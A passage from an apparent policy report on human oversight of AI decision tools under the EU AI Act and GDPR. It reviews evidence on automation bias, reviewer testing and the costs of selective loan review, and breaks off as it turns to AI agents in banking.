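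Deployers must keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may have none to examine by the time it learns which new hires performed well. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

### Later dates, and no exemption for having a person

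These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, managing workers and credit scoring. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

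One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A firm that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. For now, firms have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means.

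The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) help firms work out whether the high-risk rules apply to them. They explain that a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. A provider whose software ranks job applicants therefore can't escape the high-risk class by requiring a recruiter to approve each ranking. A system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, and human involvement can help a provider show this. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as tools that score applicants or borrowers generally do.

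Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. A European lender whose officers really decide each case could therefore fall outside Article 22 and still have to meet every obligation in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The guidelines are still a draft. Consultation closed on 23 June, and Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that the date of the final version was unclear. No final version seems to have appeared since.

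### Accuracy when a person makes the final decision

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve a tool's decisions. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

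The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, a g of 0.64 means the average combination did better than about 74% of people working alone, and a g of −0.23 means it did better than only about 41% of the group it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
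| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

A firm can therefore report truthfully that its staff decide much better with the tool than without it, even if the tool alone would have done better still. The firm also needs to compare staff using the tool with the tool alone to know what its reviewers contribute.

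Two experiments with the same design show how much the value of human review depends on the reviewers' own ability. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, which fits the data.

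The condition a reviewer has to meet can be written down. Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

which is positive only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the tool is right 73% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. In the bird experiment, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to 19, so a reviewer who catches half the errors does harm unless she spoils fewer than 3% of the correct outputs.

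This makes the meta-analysis somewhat discouraging for firms that buy good software. Its experiments ended in mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so the row in which the AI was better probably describes more workplaces now than it did then. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory and could be scored. A regulator may want a person involved for a reason those scores don't measure, which is to give an applicant someone to argue with.

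Providers often add an explanation or a confidence level to help overseers interpret an output. Across these experiments, neither made a significant difference to how well people and machines performed together, a finding directly relevant to Article 14. Explanations may still help an applicant contest a refusal, but a provider should not assume that they make reviewers more accurate.

### Professionals who knew that the tool discriminated

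Most of those experiments tested accuracy, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The "applicants" were 528 members of the public. To simulate a job, they added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they played a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used each person's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

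Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

These overseers had most of what Article 14 requires. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and overseers could ignore the advice with one click. Yet the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination.

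The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, probably because of the professionals' own preferences. They ranked gender as the least important characteristic, so they put up little resistance to advice that ignored it. Reviewers who can override a biased tool can also override a fair one, and nationality mattered more to these professionals. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

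Participants who followed the generic models' advice may have been pursuing the payment rather than deferring to a machine, since those models were right about 92% of the time in the researchers' own checks and the fair ones about 85%. In interviews afterwards, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The payment makes the experiment a weaker measure of automation bias but a more useful guide to what happens in a firm, where reviewers face the same conflict.

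The EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Joint Research Centre, reported in an early account of the study that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible if the advice changed some choices but most depended on personal preferences. Even so, the study does not prove that professionals follow software blindly.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an American experiment, found that AI advice had a much stronger effect. Its 528 participants screened CVs for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some participants followed biased advice even though they rated it as poor. Taking a test of their own unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose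 candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Prompting people to think about bias therefore seems to help a little, and a rule that asks overseers to "remain aware" might be expected to have roughly the same effect.

### Recruiters with better software

If reviewers sometimes spoil good outputs, a better tool might help because they could follow it more often. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Some received recommendations from an AI whose accuracy Dell'Acqua varied at random.

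The recruiters with the better AI assessed the applicants less accurately than the recruiters with the worse one. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to accept its recommendations automatically. Recruiters with the worse AI kept making an effort and got better at judging when to disagree with it. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

This is a stronger claim than the meta-analysis makes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that with better AI, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but it could still have improved in absolute terms because the AI was very good. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse in absolute terms because their software was better. This is one experiment with software that is now old, and a tool that hardly ever erred would presumably produce good decisions even if the recruiter never checked it. The danger comes from tools that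 are good enough for people to stop checking but still make mistakes worth catching.

Reviewers in medicine show a similar pattern. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised experiment from 2023 in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because that figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show whether the AI made the clinicians more or less accurate overall.

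### When discretion helped and when it harmed

Staff often have information about a case that was never entered into the software, and laboratory tasks leave this out. Two older field studies of discretion based on such information had opposite results.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new staff stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, ended up with staff who left sooner.

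If those managers had mostly based their exceptions on good private information, their workers should have stayed longer as a result. More likely, many exceptions reflected bias or misjudgment. Length of service is only one measure of a good hire, and managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways, but the study casts doubt on the idea that overriding a score usually improves the decision.

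In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment with firms that sell to other businesses on credit. All of the firms used an AI-based model to assess their customers, but a randomly chosen group could also adjust the model's result with a slider. The firms with the slider managed their credit risk better than those without it.

The difference is probably due to what people knew. A supplier that has traded with a customer for years may hear that the customer has lost its main contract before this shows in any data. A manager choosing among strangers for a call-centre job has only a CV and an interview, and impressions from a short interview can easily be less informative than a test. The form of discretion may also matter, because the slider let lenders add to the model's assessment while keeping most of it, whereas a manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green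 one overrides the test's ranking.

On this reading, an officer at the decorator's bank should be able to improve on the score by asking about the missed payment, because the model never had the answer. If she instead marks the decorator down because the application seems careless, she is behaving more like the hiring managers. A firm can learn which is happening by recording the reason for each override and later comparing the outcomes of overrides made for different reasons.

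### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers may also get worse over time. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm that had for years used software to account for fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do work they had once understood. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the skill fading, because the software kept producing good results.

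This case study covers only one firm, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it does show that the usual evidence of competence can miss the problem. The accountants would still have had their qualifications and years of experience, so a manager who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) measured a possible loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

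A gap of six percentage points is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce with samples of this size. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. The result matters for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without the software is less able to notice when the software misses one. It is not evidence against using the software when it works.

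A firm therefore needs to check the five abilities in Article 14 more than once. For example, an employer could have its recruiters assess a few applications each week before they see the tool's score. This would keep the recruiters in practice and, if the employer recorded the results, show whether their unaided judgment was getting worse.

### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a rule relying on reviewers may do harm if they miss many errors and add some of their own. He wrote about public agencies, but his argument applies to firms with little change.

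Green observed that many policies allow a risky tool on condition that a person oversees it. This protects people only if overseers can do what the policy expects of them. Green called the belief that they can "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*), and concluded from the research then available that people mostly can't.

Green argues that ineffective oversight is harmful, not just useless, because the promise of oversight makes a tool look acceptable. An agency can then adopt software that it could not have defended without that promise, and blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong. He concludes that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". He would shift the burden to the agency, which, before adopting a tool, would have to justify using it at all and produce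 evidence that the proposed oversight works, with both open to public scrutiny.

Green's claim about people's abilities now looks too sweeping. In the meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI improved on it considerably, and the suppliers with the slider did the same in real business. But these results still support his remedy. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, a rule that requires it everywhere, without requiring evidence that it works, will allow some arrangements that fail.

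His claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools firms would have rejected without oversight. It is at least consistent with the behaviour of the British employers who offered candidates no safeguards because they believed that a person was deciding. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a human in the loop that serves mainly to make a system look good.

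The AI Act avoids part of Green's criticism. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a person's presence doesn't excuse a bad model. Under the draft guidelines, adding a reviewer also doesn't move a system into a lighter category. The criticism applies with more force to Article 22 of the GDPR, under which adding a reviewer does move a system into a lighter category.

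Researchers who want to redesign oversight accept much of his evidence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They define oversight as effective if it makes harms fewer and less severe. This can mean taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, or, most ambitiously, achieving better results than either the person or the AI would alone. They also argue that oversight needs some people to correct individual outputs, others to monitor overall results and redesign the system, and others to enforce the rules.

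The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws similar lessons from the experiment with professionals. It recommends giving reviewers clear guidance on when to override the system, monitoring outcomes continuously, and showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases. The professionals had asked for better guidance.

These proposals are sensible, but few have much evidence yet. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better, but found only three experiments that had divided the work in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the plausible range ran from a substantial loss to a large gain. A firm could reasonably redesign its oversight along these lines, but it would still need to produce the evidence that Green asks for.

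### Testing whether an overseer can oversee

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a firm to test its reviewers. A firm could keep a file with the reviewer's name, her training certificate, a statement that she may override the tool and a photograph of the stop button. Bauer, whose company sells compliance advice, argues that such records are a poor proxy for the reviewer's ability to overturn a wrong output, because a regulator can learn from them only that someone was assigned and trained.

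The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that a checklist can mislead. The professionals who took part had some formal training and would have satisfied most checklists, but they still failed to prevent discrimination.

A better test would give reviewers outputs that the firm knows to be wrong. Suppose an employer's tool checks whether applicants have the qualifications and experience a job requires. The employer invents 200 applications, each with a clear correct answer. The tool's output is wrong for 100 and right for the rest. Half of the reviewers assess the applications with the tool's output on the screen, and the other half without it.

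| Applications | Correct without the output | Correct with the output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 where the tool is wrong | 70 | 45 |
| 100 where the tool is right | 85 | 94 |

Reviewers gave 25 fewer correct answers when they saw a wrong output than without the tool, a direct measure of automation bias, and nine more when they saw a right one. The employer has to combine these figures with the tool's real error rate to find out whether review is worthwhile. If the tool is correct on 90% of real applications, it makes 100 errors in every 1,000. Reviewers would correct 45 of those errors but change 54 correct outputs to wrong ones, leaving 109 errors, compared with 165 if they worked without the tool.

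These invented reviewers fit the pattern in the meta-analysis, doing better with the tool than without it but worse than the tool alone. If they overturned correct outputs half as often, they would introduce only 27 errors, and the total would fall to 82. The employer could therefore reduce errors without training reviewers to catch more of them, but it would miss this improvement if it counted only the errors they caught.

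The test is somewhat artificial, because reviewers will soon become suspicious if every second file contains an error. The employer could instead hide the invented files among real ones and remove them before anyone sends a letter. With 100 wrong files among 5,000, a measured catch rate of 45% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish good oversight from bad, but not to rank individual reviewers. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, or they may reasonably feel that it is trying to trap them.

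The other abilities in Article 14 need separate tests. To check that reviewers understand the tool's limits, the firm can ask them to identify the files on which it is least reliable and compare their answers with the tool's record. To check that they can stop the tool, the firm can insert a fault into a test copy and time how long they take to switch the copy off.

Fairness is harder to test, because often nobody knows the correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that EU law judges discrimination by context more than by any fixed statistic, so an overseer can't simply adopt the provider's measure of fairness. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is difficult to show that the tool influenced the overseer unduly. A firm can partly avoid this problem by using pairs of job applications that are identical except for gender or nationality. It can then check whether reviewers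 treat the two versions differently, and whether they do so more when the tool favours one of them, without knowing who deserves the job. This test would not detect unfairness that comes from a criterion that looks legitimate, such as an unbroken work history.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 45% of wrong outputs, two would catch about 70%. But both would see the same output and be influenced by it in the same way, so the real figure would probably be lower. A firm that adds a second reviewer should test the pair together.

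Deployers have to do some of this testing themselves, because a provider can test its design on a sample of users but doesn't know whether a customer will give each reviewer 30 files a day or 300. The forthcoming harmonised standard on oversight could call for test results as well as procedures from both providers and deployers. If reviewers fail the test, the deployer might hide the machine's output until they have recorded a first opinion, and then repeat the test. If they fail again, the deployer should stop relying on them to catch that kind of error and look for another safeguard, such as changing the model or restricting which cases it may decide.

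## A worked example of dividing loan decisions between model and staff

A firm that has measured how well its reviewers catch errors can calculate which decisions they should review. A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and its model makes the wrong decision on 6% of them. A wrong decision costs the lender £500 on average, and a review by a loan officer costs £15.

In this example, a decision is wrong if a careful officer who had checked every available fact would have decided differently. The definition doesn't depend on whether the applicant would have repaid, because nobody knows that at the time, and most applicants with a 12% chance of default do repay. Refusing the decorator's application was wrong because one phone call would have established that she had successfully disputed the missed payment.

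### Reviewing everything or only the doubtful cases

The lender could have its officers review all 10,000 decisions. They would correct 30% of the model's wrong decisions but wrongly reverse 2% of its right ones. Alternatively, the officers could review only the 1,000 decisions the model is least certain about, 30% of which are wrong. With a tenth as many files, they would have time to phone applicants and would correct half of the wrong decisions in this group. They would also wrongly reverse 5% of the right ones, because people more easily talk themselves out of a right answer when the case is doubtful.

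| Step | Review all 10,000 | Review the 1,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the model | 600 | 300 |
| Right decisions by the model | 9,400 | 700 |
| Errors corrected | 30% of 600 = 180 | 50% of 300 = 150 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 2% of 9,400 = 188 | 5% of 700 = 35 |
| Net improvement | −8 decisions | 115 decisions |
| Value at £500 each | −£4,000 | £57,500 |
| Cost of reviews at £15 each | £150,000 | £15,000 |
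| Monthly result | −£154,000 | £42,500 |

Having staff review every decision does not reduce the total number of errors, even before counting the cost of the review. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by almost 16 to 1, so wrongly changing 2% of the correct ones cancels out all the corrections.

Just over half of the improvement from selective review comes from choosing which cases to review. If officers reviewed the 1,000 selected files no more accurately than the full 10,000, they would correct 90 errors and reverse 14 correct decisions, and the lender would still gain £23,000. Better reviewing adds the other £19,500, and managers can influence how well officers review. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

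### When a review is worth its cost

The same reasoning works for a single case. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, *b* the chance that she spoils a right one, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. On average, the review gains *pqL* from corrections and loses (1 − *p*)*bL* from spoiled decisions. It is worthwhile when

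*p*·*q*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*b*·*L* > *c*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*q* + *b*)*L* > *c* + *bL*, so the lender should review a case when

*p* > (*c* + *bL*) / ((*q* + *b*)*L*)

With the figures for selective review, the threshold is (15 + 25)/(0.55 × 500) = 40/275, or about 14.5%. The model's average error rate on the 1,000 flagged cases is 30%, but any case with a chance of error below 14.5% should go back to the model.

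The officers' own mistakes account for £25 of the £40 in the numerator, and their time accounts for the other £15. If reviews were free, the threshold would still be 25/275, or 9.1%. Below that, officers with these error rates make decisions worse on average, however much a wrong decision costs.

### Whose losses count

The £500 covers only the lender's loss, but the decorator may also lose several weeks' work without a van. If including harm to applicants raises *L* to £2,000, the threshold becomes (15 + 100)/(0.55 × 2,000), or about 10.5%.

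The lender's interests and the public's differ over cases where the model's chance of being wrong is between 10.5% and 14.5%. Suppose there are 600 such cases a month, each with a 12.5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing them would prevent about 11 wrong decisions on balance. This would save the lender £5,625 but cost it £9,000, leaving it £3,375 worse off. Counting the applicants' losses as well, the reviews would be worth £13,500 more than they cost. A lender that calculates honestly and cares only about profit will leave these cases to the model.

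A regulator could change this by making the lender pay £1,500 to each applicant it wronged, which would raise the lender's own *L* to £2,000. But this works only for errors that are discovered, and wrongful refusals often aren't. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a mistaken refusal. The lender could therefore use a higher *L* for proposed refusals than its accounts suggest.

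### Models that abstain or defer

*Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces the "reject option", which lets a model decline to answer, to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule, under which a model should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

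For the lender, that share is £15/£500, so Chow's rule would send every case with more than a 3% chance of error to an officer. The lender's rule gives the same threshold if officers correct every error and introduce none (*q* = 1 and *b* = 0). The threshold rises from 3% to 14.5% only because officers make mistakes.

More recent research on "learning to defer" takes the person's ability into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. The case a model is least sure about is not always the best one to hand over. For instance, the model may be wrong 30% of the time about applicants with foreign company accounts, but if officers can't interpret the accounts either, they might correct only 10% of those errors. With *b* still at 5%, each review would lose £17.50. For disputed missed payments, the model may be wrong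 only 20% of the time, but if a phone call lets officers correct 80% of those errors, each review would gain £45.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a choice of what information to pay for. In its example, a bank checking a card payment for fraud can buy either the account's recent transactions or a report on the device used, whichever would help more. Similarly, the lender's software could request a letter from the phone company before an officer opens the decorator's file.

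*To Defer or Not to Defer?* also accounts for limited staff, so the cost of a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. If 1,400 cases pass the lender's threshold but the officers can review only 1,000 properly, they should take the 1,000 with the largest expected gain. Rushing through all 1,400 would probably lower *q*.

### When the model's confidence is unreliable

How well the rule works depends on how accurately the lender estimates *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. But small errors often don't matter, because the lender needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 14.5%, so mistaking 30% for 40% doesn't change the decision.

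Larger errors in the estimates can make the plan lose money. If only 10% of the 1,000 flagged decisions were wrong, officers would correct 50 of them but change 45 correct decisions to wrong ones. The net gain of five correct decisions would be worth £2,500 and the reviews would cost £15,000, so the plan would lose £12,500 instead of gaining £42,500.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose 200 applications a month involve credit files containing someone else's debts. The model estimates a 2% chance of error in these cases, but the true chance is 40%. Reviewing each case would be worth £70 after costs, yet none reaches an officer, and 80 applicants a month get the wrong decision.

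The lender also can't infer *p* from the chance of default, since a stranger's debts mistakenly recorded in an applicant's file make a wrong refusal look safe. The lender can better estimate *p* by grouping past applications by features such as missing data, conflicting records and distance from the lending threshold, then counting how often a careful check found the decision wrong in each group. These estimates will go out of date as applicants change, so the lender has to keep checking.

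### Why an override rate proves little

The lender now needs evidence that the arrangement works. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends keeping a log of overrides. Here the log would show 185 overrides in 1,000 reviews, or 18.5%, which looks like independent judgment.

Officers who overrode 185 decisions at random would have the same override rate. On average, they would correct about 55 wrong decisions and reverse about 130 correct ones, and the lender would lose roughly £52,000 a month instead of gaining £42,500.

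Real decision-makers can have similar override rates and very different results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial, with advice from an algorithm. When they overrode the advice, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. The two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

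*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved. Yet the officers' changes to its recommendations reduced profit by an average of only about 0.5% of the amount lent, and the median effect was close to zero. The lender had brought officers back because its AI was refusing too many applicants, so the high override rate was partly intentional. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers were right to refuse anyone.

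The reasons for overrides and their timing were more informative than their number. Officers added more value when they noted facts such as a borrower's suppliers, family support or explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse in the half-hour before dinner and late on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet weekly targets. Costello and colleagues, who studied trade lenders that could adjust a model's output with a slider, found that the adjustments helped only with private firms that had no public accounts or social media presence. The invented lender's log should therefore record when the officer made each decision and what information she had that was missing from the model's data.

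A low override rate is just as ambiguous, as with the recruiter's log that recorded no overrides. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early warning from the ICO about reviewers who both routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed it.

### Measuring reviewers with planted files

The lender can measure *q* directly by planting files with known errors among the flagged cases. The ICO's toolkit suggests something similar, which it calls "mystery shopping". If officers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *q* is 50%, but chance plays a large part in such a small test. When exactly half of *n* errors are caught, a standard 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

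50% ± 1.96 / (2√(*n* + 1.96²))

With 50 files, this gives a range for *q* of roughly 37% to 63%. Even at 37%, selective review would gain the lender about £23,000 a month, so the test is good enough to justify the reviews. It is less useful for setting the threshold, which could be from 12% to 19%. With 200 files, the range for *q* would narrow to about 43% to 57%.

To measure *b*, the lender also has to plant files that the model gets right. If officers wrongly overturn the model on 5 of 100 such files, the 95% range for *b* is about 2% to 11%, and the threshold could be from 10% to 23%. The lender therefore needs to include more files that the model gets right than files it gets wrong.

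Past mistakes, with names and other identifying details changed, make better test material than invented errors, because staff tend to invent the kinds that they and the officers already know about. Each test file should be as hard to judge as a real one, since officers who catch an income of £300,000 typed in place of £30,000 may still miss another person's debts in the applicant's file.

### Sampling the 9,000 unreviewed cases

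The lender cannot use planted files to check the 9,000 decisions that officers never see. These decisions include the model's other 300 errors, an error rate of 3.3%. To check this rate, the lender could pick 100 of the decisions at random each month and have a senior officer decide them afresh without seeing the model's answers. At £45 for each careful check, this would cost £4,500 a month.

After three months she has checked 300 files and found 10 wrong decisions. The 95% range for the error rate is about 1.8% to 6%, or between 160 and 540 wrong decisions a month. Even the top of that range is far below 14.5%, so sending all 9,000 cases to officers would not be worth the cost.

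An acceptable average can hide a group that needs attention, as in the American bank's back-test. The 200 monthly applications with a stranger's debts would account for about three of the ten errors. The senior officer might notice this if she read the ten files together, but not if she only counted them. The lender could then check another 50 files with the same warning signs, such as two addresses for one applicant, and change the selection rule if many are wrong.

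The ICO's toolkit asks firms to document their sampling method, sample size and tolerance for error. The lender should set the tolerance before it sees the results. It might decide to investigate if more than 18 of the 300 files are wrong. If the true error rate were still 3.3%, that would happen in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

Sampling does not change the legal status of the 9,000 decisions, which remain solely automated even if the lender can prove that its officers would make worse decisions. The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. In the UK, the lender must therefore give refused applicants the legal safeguards. In the EU, it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

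The lender would be wise to offer the same safeguards to applicants refused after a review, so that their rights don't depend on how carefully an officer read their file.

### Testing overrides when refused applicants never borrow

So far the lender has compared its officers with a more careful officer. It should also find out whether their overrides lead to better loans. The lender eventually learns whether someone repays if an officer approves them against the model's recommendation, but it never learns whether someone she refused against that recommendation would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

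Missing outcomes can greatly outnumber known ones. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the American lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans that later reached a clear outcome. The rejected applications, which have no repayment record, make up about 86% of the total.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) draws on a lender that approved 1,967 loans at random, which gives unusually good evidence of how refused applicants might have repaid. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those the lender approved normally. A model tested only on normally approved loans therefore looks more accurate than it is. Techniques that guess how refused applicants would have behaved, known as reject inference, improved the models only modestly. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted gave the worst results of any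 method tested. Overrides make refused applicants' behaviour harder to guess, because officers may act on facts that are not in the data.

The lender could avoid the guesswork with an experiment. Over ten months, it would send a random half of its 10,000 flagged applications to officers and let the model decide the rest.

| | Officers review | Model decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
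| Approved | 2,925 | 2,900 |
| Defaulted | 265 | 320 |
| Repaid | 2,660 | 2,580 |

Because the lender split the applications at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers lent to 80 more of these people than the model did, so they must have wrongly refused about 80 fewer. The lender can work this out without knowing how many of them either one refused. The officers also made 55 fewer bad loans.

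If a good loan earns £500 and a bad one loses £4,500, as at the decorator's bank, the officers' decisions were worth £287,500 more than the model's. That is £57.50 per application, the same as in the monthly calculation, before the £15 cost of review. Chance alone would typically move the total by about £115,000, so the result is fairly convincing but not conclusive.

In the model's half of the experiment, every decision would be solely automated. If a person has to decide every case, the lender can instead randomise whether officers see the model's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this design measures how much the recommendation helps, even though the lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. The design gives only a range for how well the model would do alone. For example, if the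 model would have approved 300 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Angelova and colleagues found the reverse for most judges in another city. The algorithms, courts and measures differed, so both studies could be right, but a lender can't assume that either result applies to its own loan officers.

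Without an experiment, the lender could compare strict and lenient officers, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges. If it assigns files by rota, each officer should get a similar mix of applicants. The lender can then use the lenient officers' loans to see how well some of the applicants a strict officer would have refused repay. This works only if the officers differ enough in how many applicants they approve.

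The most direct test is to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice. If 20% of them defaulted, the lender would lose an average of £500 per loan, so 100 loans would cost it £50,000 and leave 20 people with debts they couldn't repay. The lender should therefore keep the loans small and leave out anyone who plainly can't afford one, even though it will then learn nothing about those applicants.

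## AI agents in British finance and the limits of case-by-case approval

The lender's officers reviewed one decision at a time. An AI agent makes many smaller choices to reach a result, which makes it harder to say what a person should review. Suppose a British bank has an agent handle complaints about overdraft charges. A customer writes that the bank charged her £90 while she was in hospital. The agent reads her message, searches a year of transactions, finds the bank's policy on illness, decides whether to refund her, makes any payment and writes the letter. This takes about 30 steps and two minutes.

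An employee who approves the result sees a letter and an amount. Both may seem reasonable even if the agent looked up the wrong month at the fourth step. To catch the mistake, she would have to redo much of the work, which might take ten minutes. For 20,000 complaints a month, that would take over 3,300 hours, or about 24 full-time staff, so the bank would have little reason to use the agent. At one minute per complaint, two or three people would be enough, but they could check little more than whether the letter made sense.

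### Five roles for a person

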